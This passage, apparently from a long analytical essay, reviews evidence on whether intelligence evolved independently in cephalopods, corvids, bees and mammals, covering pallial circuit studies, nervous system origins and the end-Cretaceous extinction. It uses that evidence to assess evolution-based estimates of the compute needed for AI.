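An animal doesn't need a hippocampus like ours to pass a test of episodic-like memory. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (2025) notes that scrub-jays pass a test similar to the cuttlefish one, although birds lack a mammal's cortex, and suggests that different species meet similar demands on memory with different neural architectures. But passing may not show that an animal is especially intelligent. Schnell and colleagues list magpies, apes, rodents and zebrafish among the animals that have passed a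 version of the test, so it is weak evidence that cuttlefish are as intelligent as crows.

Octopuses have mostly failed this kind of memory test. In *Unruly octopuses are the rule*, Poncet, Desnous and colleagues (2022) tested seven of them using food in closed pots. Each animal first had to learn which food returned after which delay, and passed this stage by making eight correct choices in any ten consecutive trials. None of the first three did so in 40 trials, so the researchers gave the next four up to 80. Only one of the seven, Teddy, passed. She then succeeded in the full memory test in 21 trials.

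The rule for passing was easy to meet by chance. An octopus choosing at random would have a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right in a given set of ten trials, but 80 trials contain so many overlapping sets that it would pass more than a third of the time. Teddy's success in the full test is better evidence, because a guessing animal would do as well within 21 trials less than a tenth of the time. She probably learned the task, but one success among seven is weak evidence that octopuses in general have this memory.

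The other octopuses used simpler strategies, such as returning to the same pot for nine or ten trials in a row. Poncet and colleagues think that octopuses may have less need to keep track of time. A cuttlefish hunts moving prey in the open, where every trip is dangerous. An octopus can hide in a crevice and eats many mussels and snails, which do not reappear within a few hours. If so, the failure may have more to do with feeding habits than with intelligence, but it is still a reason not to assume that octopuses can do everything cuttlefish can.

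### Sceptics and enthusiasts

In the review *How intelligent is a cephalopod?* (2020), Schnell and colleagues, who study these animals closely, wrote that many claims of complex cognition rest largely on anecdotes. They also argued that flexible behaviour is not good evidence of complex cognition, because simpler mechanisms can produce such behaviour. An octopus that hides in a shell, changes colour or opens a jar may be reasoning about its situation, or it may be combining inherited responses with trial and error.

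The evidence for cephalopods has large gaps when measured against the four abilities that Emery and Clayton proposed. Researchers have not shown that a cephalopod understands why a tool works, or that it can use one tool to get another. No cephalopod experiment matches the one in which New Caledonian crows chose a tool for a problem they would meet again later. No test battery comparable to the one for apes exists for cephalopods, and the evidence for social learning is far weaker than for corvids. The strongest results concern memory and self-control, which are necessary for complex cognition but also occur in animals that seem to have little complex cognition.

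Barton and Barrett argue that octopuses behave intelligently in some ways, but that it is a mistake to assume the processes behind this behaviour resemble ours. An octopus's arms sense and taste on their own, and its brain lacks the orderly map of the body found in a mammal's brain. Barton and Barrett answer "not much" when asked how far similar pressures led to similar intelligence in cephalopods and vertebrates. They would extend the same caution to crows and dolphins.

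If they are right, octopuses did not repeat a step that our ancestors took, and step 5 of the argument from convergence loses much of its support. But a different route to the same ability could also be encouraging, because if several designs can solve unfamiliar problems, a search that fails to find one may still find another. How encouraging this is depends on whether the octopus's route could lead any further, which nobody knows.

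Other researchers are much more confident. *Towards an Integrated Study of Camouflage and Cognition in Cephalopods* (2025) argues that vertebrates and cephalopods have similarly complex cognition, though it concedes that parts of cephalopod cognition remain untested. It proposes using camouflage to test whether an animal knows that a hidden object still exists and whether it deceives predators. The animal can't point or speak, but moment-to-moment changes in its skin might show researchers what it expects.

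Enthusiasts are right that the tests so far may underestimate cephalopods. An octopus that ignores the experimenter's rules might be bored or curious, and a researcher has only a year or two to work with each animal. With crows, researchers have had decades to design experiments around the birds' habits. These are good reasons to keep an open mind about what cephalopods can do, but the evidence still has gaps.

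### Why a short-lived loner might need a large brain

The usual explanations of intelligence don't easily account for cephalopods. Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots mostly live long lives in complicated societies, and a long life gives an animal more time to benefit from a brain that takes a lot of energy to grow and run. But most cephalopods die after breeding once, give their young little or no care, and often eat each other.

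In *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019), Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues proposed that the explanation lies in the loss of the shell. The ancestors of coleoids lived in external shells and used gas-filled chambers to float, as nautiluses do today. According to *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* (2021), the lineage probably moved its shell inside the body in the Carboniferous or Permian period, more than 250 million years ago. That left a soft, nutritious animal exposed to predators, fish among them. Amodio and colleagues argue that this had two effects:

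- Heavy predation prevented long lives from evolving. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does better to grow fast and breed early than to invest in a long old age.
- Without a heavy shell, the animals could move faster and live in places that a nautilus cannot use. Many of these habitats rewarded quick decisions, varied defences and ways of getting at hidden food.

On this account, a large brain soon makes up for the resources it uses by helping the animal survive each day, so a short life alone need not rule one out. But a solitary life limits what the brain can do. A young octopus must work out for itself how to open a clam, and what it learns is lost when it dies.

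Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested predictions from a mathematical model of brain evolution on 79 species. In the model, animals that learn from each other benefit from a long childhood because there is a lot to copy. Animals that learn by trial and error need to start using their skills early, and a larger brain benefits them only if those skills bring in enough food to fuel it. The model therefore predicts larger brains in rich, complicated habitats and no benefit from living in groups. The researchers registered these predictions in advance and searched 3,933 papers for data.

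Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than open-water species, an effect about two thirds as strong as that of body size itself. Species found in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. The estimated effect of living in groups was slightly negative, but the data are compatible with no effect.

This is good evidence against the idea that large brains evolve only to manage social life. It is weaker evidence about what drove brain growth in cephalopods, because it is a correlation among living species and uses brain volume, which is a poor guide to how neurons are connected. Basava and colleagues emphasise food and Amodio and colleagues emphasise predators, but shallow seabeds probably have plenty of both, so the pattern fits either account.

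### Bees

Insects might be a further case. They are more closely related to octopuses than to us, but the common ancestor of insects and octopuses was also a simple animal. Barton and Barrett name arthropods, the group that includes insects, as a third lineage that evolved a complex, centralised brain, alongside vertebrates and cephalopods. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only in two steps, with no reward after the first. Bees left alone with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. About a third of the untrained bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever receiving that extra reward.

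Bees also learn from one another, with about a million neurons each, fewer than one for every 400 in an octopus. Either small brains can support a surprising amount of cognition, or this kind of social learning requires less than it seems to. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016) supports the second explanation. It traces the spread of string pulling among bumblebees to ordinary learning by association, helped by an interest in places where other bees are feeding. Bees have also shown their abilities mostly in tasks similar to finding nectar. They are a reasonable candidate for a separate origin of sophisticated learning, but there is little reason yet to think they can solve problems as crows do. Their success at social learning also makes octopuses' copying of colour choices look less remarkable.

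### An earlier stage than crows and apes

On present evidence, cephalopod cognition is less advanced than that of crows and apes. Cephalopods, which are relatives of snails, evolved a large brain with a specialised memory system independently of vertebrates. At least some of them can wait for better food and use the memory of a particular meal to decide where to go next. These abilities are closer to what researchers have shown in rats than to what they have shown in ravens, and the abilities no one has shown in cephalopods are largely the ones that set corvids and apes apart.

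If octopuses do not count as crow-level, the earlier calculation has two separate origins, corvids and elephants, instead of three. Two origins would still favour an average of 3 per planet over an average of one in a million by a factor of about 450 billion, but they would favour it over an average of 0.1 by a factor of only about 50, instead of 1,500. Dolphins could replace octopuses and bring the count back to three, but every animal on the list would then be a vertebrate.

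## What had the common ancestors already evolved?

A second lineage provides independent evidence only about the steps that evolved after it split from ours. Crows and humans, for instance, both inherited a pallium from their common ancestor. If a pallium almost never evolves, the intelligence of both lineages depends on the same lucky event, and studying crows cannot show how unlikely that event was.

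| Lineage | When its last common ancestor with humans lived | What that ancestor probably had | Stretch of our ancestry tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | A small mammalian brain with a neocortex | From early placental mammals onwards |
| Birds | About 320 million years ago | A small vertebrate brain with a pallium but no neocortex | From early land vertebrates onwards |
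| Cephalopods | At least 560 million years ago | Neurons and light-sensitive proteins, and possibly a simple brain | From a small wormlike animal onwards |
| Insects (a possible case) | At least 560 million years ago | The same, since this is the same ancestor | The same |

Recent studies of bird brains put the split between the bird and mammal lineages at about 320 million years ago, slightly earlier than the 300 million that Shulman and Bostrom used. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* concludes that the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles probably already had all the subdivisions of the pallium.

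Only cephalopods, and perhaps insects, can test whether the steps towards intelligence between 560 and 320 million years ago were a lucky accident. An octopus doesn't have to be as clever as a crow to provide that test. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes the ancestor of birds and mammals as a lizard-like creature. Nobody can test its abilities, but if living lizards are a fair guide, an octopus probably learns and remembers at least as well as it did. Cephalopods would then test the steps from a worm to an animal of roughly that level, and birds would test the steps from there to abilities like an ape's. Doubts about whether octopuses are as clever as crows would therefore matter less.

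But two brains with similar abilities may not have the same potential to evolve further. Our brains evolved from that of an early land vertebrate, and the octopus brain may not be able to evolve much beyond its present abilities. In that case, cephalopods would show that evolution easily reaches a certain level of ability, but not that it easily produces a brain that can go further.

Evidence from insects would help because a single origin leaves so much uncertainty, as the earlier calculation showed. But insects and octopuses shared ancestors after their line split from ours, so any brain those ancestors evolved would count as only one origin.

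### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

The neocortex has six layers of neurons, while a bird's pallium consists mostly of clumps of neurons without obvious layers. A century ago, anatomists took this as a sign that birds act largely by reflex. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. In both, the first of three main groups of neurons receives sensory information relayed by the thalamus, the second combines it, and the third sends the result out of the pallium.

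Birds have such a circuit in both the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass that bulges into the interior of the forebrain, and the hyperpallium, which lies above it.

| Job | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Combine signals | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
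| Send signals out | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist who studied embryos, concluded the opposite. The neocortex grows from the dorsal (upper) part of the embryo's pallium, but the DVR grows from parts that in mammals mostly produce the amygdala and the cortex that handles smell. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* makes the same objection to theories that match neurons in the DVR with neurons in the neocortex.

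If Karten was right, birds and mammals inherited the basic circuit of the neocortex from a common ancestor that lived 320 million years ago, so we can't use birds to judge whether evolving it took luck. If Puelles was right, such a circuit evolved at least twice.

### Three studies of the chicken brain

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, was one of three papers on this question published in *Science* in February 2025. It compared how the circuits form in amniotes, the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles. The researchers injected different chick embryos early, midway and late in the period when the pallium forms its neurons. They used a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which marks the neurons that form around the time of injection. This let them work out the order in which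 the parts of the circuit gain their neurons.

In a mouse's neocortex, the output neurons form first and the neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. The chick's hyperpallium follows neither order, since neurons that formed midway and those that formed late both ended up in all three stations. Geckos also have two circuits. The lower one forms much like the chick's DVR, while the upper one starts with output neurons, like the neocortex. The gecko result comes from only eight embryos, too few for a statistical test.

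The team then measured which genes were active in single neurons that had formed early, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. A computer program grouped the cells by similarity in gene activity, without regard to species. Of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which stimulate other cells and carry most long-distance signals, four came almost entirely from one species. All four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, contained a good mixture of both species.

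Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated the growth of the mouse and chick circuits as networks with random connections. The two networks developed similar patterns of spontaneous activity despite their different timetables. This weakly supports the idea that similar needs shaped the two circuits, because the simulation left out most of what distinguishes real wiring from random wiring.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, surveyed the whole adult pallium. They measured gene activity in the nuclei of 91,829 chicken cells and used three statistical methods to compare the cell types with those of mice and a lizard. Nearly every inhibitory type in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse, although the proportions differed. One family of inhibitory neurons common in the mammalian pallium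 made up only about 6% of the chicken's. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus also matched across the three animals, but those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged a great deal.

One partial exception was that some neurons in the chicken's mesopallium, a region next to the nidopallium, resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. The preprint called this a homology, but the version in *Science* describes the gene activity patterns only as "akin".

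The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), examined how cells control their genes. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that affect which cells use a gene, and each cell type has characteristic short sequences in its enhancers. The researchers trained five neural networks to predict a cell's type from these stretches of DNA, two using mouse data, two using human data and one using chicken data. They then gave the mouse and human networks the 100 most distinctive stretches from each chicken cell type.

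The networks matched almost every non-neuronal chicken cell to the right mammalian type and recognised the broad classes of neuron. As a check, the team looked at an enhancer used by microglia, the brain's immune cells. All five networks relied on the same short sequences within it, and when the team altered those sequences in mouse cells, the enhancer became less active. Excitatory neurons were again the least similar between birds and mammals. The mesopallium and the deep neocortical layers were again the closest match, which is reassuring because the method was so different.

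### What the chicken studies settle

Experts disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on chicks, mice and geckos, said both were right.

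Part of the disagreement is about what homology means. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that neurons inherited from a common ancestor should still form in the same part of the embryo and in the same order. They cite their earlier finding that the neurons of the cerebellum form in the same order across several amniotes. Other biologists would call two cells homologous if they use the same genes, wherever and whenever they form.

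Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons in the hyperpallium and the nidopallium become more alike late in development, which weakens the assumption. These neurons come from different parts of the embryo, so in birds a neuron's place of origin does not always determine what it becomes. An inherited circuit's development could perhaps change while its function stayed the same.

The differences in gene activity are better evidence for separate origins, because they don't depend on this assumption. Although 320 million years is long enough for inherited neurons to change beyond recognition, the inhibitory neurons and the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus have remained recognisable. If the excitatory neurons of the neocortex and the DVR had the same origin, they must have changed much faster than the others.

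Similar gene activity does not prove a common origin either. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* reports that chickens and turtles have neurons that use genes typical of the neocortex. Other researchers found similar gene activity in the nidopallium and parts of the hyperpallium, and *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* suggests that the two regions separately adopted the same developmental programme. The same could have happened in birds and mammals.

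Zaremba (2025) describes the result as a mosaic in her dissertation, *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*. She found little support for the homologies that Karten's followers had proposed from the circuits, but she also rejects any simple pairing of bird and mammal brain regions. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Birds and mammals inherited the inhibitory neurons, the hippocampus and much of the regulatory machinery, then separately evolved the excitatory neurons that carry signals through the three stations. Marco Grillo, a co-author of the first paper, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in a Stockholm University press release, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison is apt because birds and bats evolved their wings separately from inherited forelimb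 bones.

In the argument from convergence, birds count as a separate origin of a neocortex-like circuit, though their ancestor already had much of the necessary material. They are weaker evidence if an ancestor with that material was bound to develop such a circuit. Tosches thinks there may be only a few ways to build an intelligent brain within vertebrates.

All three studies examined chickens, which are not known for crow-like intelligence. The circuits they describe are therefore common to birds in general and do not explain what sets crows apart from chickens.

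### Did the ancestor of octopuses and humans have a brain?

No known fossil shows the nervous system of the ancestor we share with octopuses. Biologists agree that it had neurons but disagree about whether these formed a central nervous system, with a brain and nerve cords, or a net spread through the body, as in a sea anemone.

Embryos provide evidence that animals inherited a centralised nervous system from a common ancestor. Along the nerve cords of vertebrates and fruit flies, several genes switch on in parallel bands, in the same order from the midline outwards. *Molecular Architecture of Annelid Nerve Cord Supports Common Origin of Nervous System Centralization in Bilateria* (Denes and colleagues, 2007) reports a very similar pattern in a ragworm, a distant relative of both, and shows that corresponding bands produce similar kinds of neuron in the ragworm and in vertebrates. Because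 three lineages are unlikely to have arrived at such a specific arrangement by chance, Denes and colleagues inferred that their common ancestor already had a nerve cord organised this way.

*Profiling by Image Registration Reveals Common Origin of Annelid Mushroom Bodies and Vertebrate Pallium* (Tomer et al., 2010) makes a similar case for part of the brain. Tomer and colleagues mapped gene activity in ragworm larvae and found that the mushroom bodies, learning centres like those of insects, develop from cells whose combination of active genes resembles that of the vertebrate pallium. They propose that the ancestor already had a small sensory centre from which both structures descend.

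Martín-Durán and colleagues (2018) tested the pattern on a wider range of animals in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*. They studied several simple marine worms, microscopic rotifers, ribbon worms and brachiopods, which look like clams but are not molluscs. None had the full arrangement of bands along its nerve cords. *Owenia*, a segmented worm from the same phylum as the ragworm, also lacked it, although its trunk has a nerve cord comparable to those of flies and vertebrates.

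*Owenia* has a nerve cord without the bands, so the bands are not needed to make one. Martín-Durán and colleagues concluded that the similar nerve cords of vertebrates, flies and some worms probably evolved independently. The cords could still come from one inherited plan if many lineages lost the bands, but each additional animal without them makes that explanation less likely.

Their study seems to be the better guide to nerve cords because it covers more of the animal kingdom. It is weaker evidence about brains, since an animal with no cord in its trunk could still have had a cluster of neurons in its head. Any such cluster in the ancestor was probably very small. Most molluscs have only a few separate clusters of neurons joined by cords, and the octopus's large brain evolved much later, within the cephalopods.

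The dispute affects where the cephalopod test begins. If the common ancestor had only a nerve net, vertebrates and cephalopods separately gathered their neurons into a brain, so this step was probably not very hard. If it already had a small brain, comparing the two groups cannot show how lucky the evolution of that first brain was.

### Old genes in new organs

Biologists use the term deep homology for structures that evolved separately but depend on genetic machinery inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes are the standard example. They use inherited opsins, and in many animals the same gene, *Pax6*, starts their development.

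In *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene in Drosophila*, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) switched on the fruit fly's version of *Pax6* in parts of the body where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the flies' legs, wings and antennae. The mouse's version had the same effect, but the eyes that grew were fly eyes. Flies and mice had inherited the same gene for triggering eye development, but each lineage used it to build a different kind of eye.

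This shared machinery can be extensive. *Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression for Convergent Evolution of Camera Eye Between Octopus and Human* (Ogura, Ikeo and Gojobori, 2004) compared 1,052 genes active in the octopus eye with those active in the human eye and found 729 in both. Many of these genes do routine work in all sorts of cells, so the number exaggerates how much of the eye itself was inherited, but the octopus did not have to evolve an eye from nothing.

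Brains show a similar mixture. Protocadherins are proteins on the surface of neurons that help them recognise one another while forming connections. Albertin and colleagues (2015), in *The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties*, counted 168 protocadherin genes in an octopus, more than twice as many as mammals have. Vertebrates and octopuses enlarged this gene family separately. Zolotarov and colleagues (2022) reported in *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain* that octopuses and their relatives also gained many new microRNAs, which are short molecules that regulate how cells use their genes. The new microRNAs are mostly active in nervous tissue, and the researchers knew of comparable increases only in vertebrates.

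Deep homology weakens the argument from convergence only if the inherited part was necessary. Opsins may have been convenient for evolving eyes but not necessary. Sponge larvae have no opsins or neurons, yet they steer away from light, and Rivera and colleagues (2012) found in *Blue-light-receptive cryptochrome is expressed in a sponge eye lacking neurons and opsin* that the larvae probably detect it with a different protein, a cryptochrome. If lineages without opsins could have evolved good eyes using something else, then good eyes depended little on the luck of inheriting opsins. Nobody knows whether brains could likewise have evolved without protocadherins.

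### Was the first nervous system easy to extend?

Shulman and Bostrom worry that the common ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had a genetic or physiological mechanism, still unnoticed, that was essential for every large brain that followed and extremely unlikely to evolve. Shulman lists this among the main possibilities that remain given what we know about animal intelligence. The others are that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or that the hard step lies beyond the intelligence of animals like crows and chimpanzees.

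Suppose many nervous system designs would work well for a worm, but only one in a thousand can grow into a large brain. On most planets, animals would start with one of the other designs and remain simple. Every civilisation would find that its own planet had started with the rare design, and probably that several lineages there had become intelligent, since all the descendants of the ancestral worm could build on the same design. Octopuses, crows and elephants are therefore what we would expect under this hypothesis, and discovering other intelligent descendants of the same worm would not count against it.

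Luck of this kind would mean the evolution anchor is too low, because the unlucky planets would have many worms but no intelligent animals. Shulman thinks early hard steps are generally less of a problem for AI, partly because researchers can learn from dissecting simple nervous systems. But that helps only if they can identify the feature that allowed intelligence to evolve.

We can test the hypothesis that intelligence depended on a lucky inherited feature by comparing how different brains became large. If vertebrates, cephalopods and insects all relied on one peculiar inherited mechanism, it would be a good candidate for that feature. Protocadherins are a possible example, although their separate expansions in vertebrates and cephalopods may only show that evolution tends to reuse what is available. The chicken studies are evidence against such a mechanism over the last 320 million years,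 since birds and mammals built similar circuits from different excitatory neurons. However, the hypothesis concerns a much earlier period, and birds and mammals inherited the inhibitory neurons in these circuits from their common ancestor.

Another approach is to look for something special in the neuron itself. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, which makes an undiscovered special property less likely, but the models could still miss a subtle one that matters.

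Artificial neural networks also count against the hypothesis. Their units are far simpler than real neurons, yet engineers have repeatedly made the networks more capable by making them larger. If designs that scale well were extremely rare among nervous systems, it would be odd for engineers to have found one within decades. However, the engineers tried many designs and kept the ones that scaled, and they took the basic idea of a neuron from animals that may have had the lucky design.

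### Did nervous systems evolve twice?

The best test would be a nervous system that evolved separately from ours. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once in Earth's history. Work on comb jellies has since put this in doubt. Comb jellies are transparent sea animals, not closely related to jellyfish, that have neurons and muscles but no brain like ours.

The argument that neurons evolved twice starts from the animal family tree. Comb jellies have neurons, but sponges don't. If comb jellies were the first to split from all other animals, sponges are more closely related to us than comb jellies are. In that case, either neurons evolved twice, or the common ancestor of all animals had them and sponges lost them.

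Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, compared chromosomes to find out whether comb jellies (ctenophores) or sponges split off first from other animals. They identified groups of genes that sit on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in the single-celled relatives of animals. In sponges, jellyfish and animals like us, the same groups have fused and their genes have become thoroughly mixed. Mixed genes are very unlikely to separate into their original groups again, so sponges probably inherited the mixture from an ancestor that they share with us but not with comb jellies. This is strong evidence that comb jellies split off first, but the question is not settled. In *A Large and Consistent Phylogenomic Dataset Supports Sponges as the Sister Group to All Other Animals*, Simion and colleagues (2017) had concluded from a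 large set of gene sequences that sponges split off first.

Comb jelly neurons are also unusual. *The ctenophore genome and the evolutionary origins of neural systems* (Moroz et al., 2014) found that comb jellies lack many of the genes other animals use to make and detect common chemical messengers such as serotonin and dopamine, and proposed that their nervous system evolved independently. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (Burkhardt et al., 2023) reconstructed part of a young comb jelly's nerve net from electron microscope images. Its neurons were fused through a continuous membrane, whereas ours have gaps that signals must cross.

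Two origins of neurons are therefore a serious possibility, though neurons that evolved once could also have diverged this much over more than half a billion years. Even separate origins would not have been fully independent, because some synaptic proteins are older than neurons and also occur in sponges and single-celled organisms.

If neurons evolved a second time in comb jellies, that would suggest they are not very hard to evolve from the first animals. But it would do little to show that most simple nervous systems can be extended into large brains. The comb jellies' nervous system has had as long to develop as ours and has never produced a large brain, which is what we would expect if most simple nervous systems cannot be extended.

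However, the failure of comb jellies to evolve large brains is weak evidence that few nervous systems can be extended. If half of all new nervous systems can be extended, and a group like the comb jellies would make use of this one time in ten, the chance that the group stays simple is 95%. If only one in a thousand can be extended, the chance is 99.99%. The failure therefore makes the second hypothesis only about 5% more probable relative to the first.

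## Could one planet's history have favoured all these lineages at once?

The earlier calculation treated octopuses, corvids and elephants as independent trials. They may not be independent, because they share ancestors with us and evolved on the same planet. They all depend on the same oxygen, and a catastrophe that changes life for one lineage can change it for the others. If something in Earth's history favoured large brains in general, several intelligent lineages could result from a single piece of luck.

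The possibility that Earth's history favoured all these lineages raises the same problem as a lucky shared ancestor. If only one planet in a thousand had a history that suits large brains, nearly every civilisation would live on such a planet and find clever animals around it. A civilisation therefore could not infer from animals like crows and octopuses how lucky its planet had been.

A lucky planet may matter less for AI forecasting than a lucky mutation. An engineer who copies evolution has to search for useful changes to a brain, because nobody knows which random changes will help. But the engineer chooses the conditions of the search. How much harder a lucky planet makes the task depends on whether an engineer could recognise and reproduce the conditions that made it lucky.

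### The extinction 66 million years ago

An asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago, and every dinosaur lineage except the birds died out. On the traditional account, mammals' brains had stayed small until then. The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with that expected for a typical mammal of the same body size. According to *Necdin*, a review of research on a protein in mammalian neurons, the quotient was about 0.25 in mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs and is more than 7 in humans.

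A sceptic could argue that the dinosaurs held the ecological roles in which intelligence would have been useful, and that only a catastrophe could remove them, one severe enough to kill the dinosaurs but mild enough to spare the ancestors of today's birds and mammals. In that case, ravens and elephants are not evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because their intelligence depended on the same accident as ours.

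Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, tested the traditional account by using CT scans of fossil skulls to measure the space that each brain had filled. They included 34 new scans, half from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago). Relative brain size fell after the extinction because the survivors' bodies grew faster than their brains as they took over roles that the dinosaurs had left. *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) ‘Archaic’ Mammal Onychodectes* describes one of these animals, whose neocortex covered only a small area on top of the brain.

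Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, separately in several mammal groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and the group that contains whales and cattle. Much of the growth was in the neocortex. Bertrand and colleagues think that bigger brains became worthwhile once ecosystems had filled up and competition had increased.

The fossils therefore don't support the idea that removing the dinosaurs immediately favoured intelligence. The ancestors of mammals had already gone through bursts of brain growth during the age of dinosaurs, when the neocortex first appeared. The extinction could still have been necessary for intelligence, because mammals had previously ranged from about the size of a shrew to that of a badger, too small to carry a brain as large as an elephant's. But this limit may not have ruled out complex cognition, since ravens have it and weigh much less than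 badgers.

The extinction's effect is hard to isolate because body and brain evolution sped up around the origin of placental mammals, which may have come shortly before the extinction or just after it. The fossil record is also geographically uneven. *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* reports that about 80% of the known land deposits spanning the extinction are in North America, and the newly discovered Paleocene skulls in the brain study came from New Mexico and Colorado.

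### Birds and dinosaurs

The bird record gives the sceptic more support. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, compared brain and body size in more than 2,000 living and extinct birds and 12 other dinosaurs to find where in the family tree the relationship between the two had shifted. Among early birds, they placed only one shift in the Cretaceous, the last period before the mass extinction, and nine in the Paleocene, just after it. Makovicky and Reddy (2020), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the study, also emphasise the changes after the extinction.

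One explanation is that large brains help animals cope with sudden change. Birds on islands, where conditions can fluctuate widely, have evolved larger brains for their size than their mainland relatives. The disruption after the asteroid impact may have favoured larger-brained birds worldwide.

However, relative brain size can increase even as the brain itself shrinks. At the first big shift within Neoaves, the group that includes most living birds, average body size fell to about 7% of its earlier value and average brain size to about half. Those birds had larger brains for their bodies mainly because their bodies had shrunk. It is unclear whether they were more intelligent, because neurons can't be counted in fossils.

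Crows and their relatives became about 5.5 times as heavy as their songbird ancestors, and their brains became about 4.5 times as large. The relationship between brain and body size in other songbirds would predict brains only about three times as large. Ksepka and colleagues date the main spread of living corvids and parrots to the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago. *Niche expansion and adaptive divergence in the global radiation of crows* finds a further increase in relative brain size with the origin of the genus that contains crows and ravens, about 10 million years ago. Corvids' unusually large brains therefore evolved at least 40 million years after the asteroid impact.

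Dolphins also seem to have evolved large brains long after the extinction, although the dates are less certain than they once appeared. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, argue that earlier studies estimated body size inconsistently for whales that lived before and after about 34 million years ago, which distorted the pattern of relative brain size. The first jump in relative brain size, previously dated to about 35 million years ago, may therefore be partly an artefact.

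Ksepka and colleagues found three separate shifts towards larger relative brains among the dinosaurs they studied, including one in the group from which birds descend. The relationship between brain and body size also changed faster in dinosaurs and the earliest birds than in most later birds. No known dinosaur had a brain like a crow's, but these shifts are hard to reconcile with the idea that brain evolution had stalled.

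### Octopuses before the asteroid

Cephalopods provide a cleaner test. The octopus and cuttlefish lineages split roughly 250 million years ago, and both probably inherited an enlarged brain from their common ancestor. If so, that brain evolved more than 180 million years before the asteroid, so the extinction cannot have made it possible.

*Earliest octopuses were giant top predators in Cretaceous oceans* (Ikegami, Mutterlose and colleagues, 2026) describes huge fossil octopus jaws between 100 and 72 million years old. The jaws were more worn on one side, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency presents as possible "handedness" and a sign of an advanced brain. An outside expert quoted by KION, a Californian broadcaster, found this plausible but said it was impossible to tell how clever the animals were. That caution seems right, because jaw wear is very indirect evidence of intelligence.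 The family tree is much better evidence that cephalopod brains grew before the extinction.

Cephalopods mainly provide evidence about the earlier stretch of brain evolution, so they can't settle the question for birds and mammals. The evidence on the later stretch comes from animals whose brains reached their largest size after the asteroid impact. One could reasonably object that all of these cases required that impact, although the long delays before the largest brains evolved make the connection weaker than it first seems.

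If the objection is right, the luck was in the planet's history. Planets that never lost their dominant animals would still have had plenty of worms, fish and reptiles, whose computation the evolution anchor leaves out. But such luck need not have been very rare. Palaeontologists usually count five major mass extinctions in roughly the last 500 million years, so dominant animals on Earth have lost their place several times. This record is also biased, because nobody could be living on a planet where one of the extinctions had killed everything.

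The 66 million years since the extinction are about a tenth of the period the anchor covers, so simulating them would take about 10^40 FLOP. If only one such extinction in a hundred leads to large brains, an engineer who saved the simulation just before the extinction and tried different versions of it would need about 10^42 FLOP on average, ten times the anchor. Repeating the whole history each time would take about 10^43. Even the smaller figure is probably too high, because an engineer could remove the dominant animals deliberately, or leave out the dinosaurs and reward problem-solving directly.

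### Competition between fish and cephalopods

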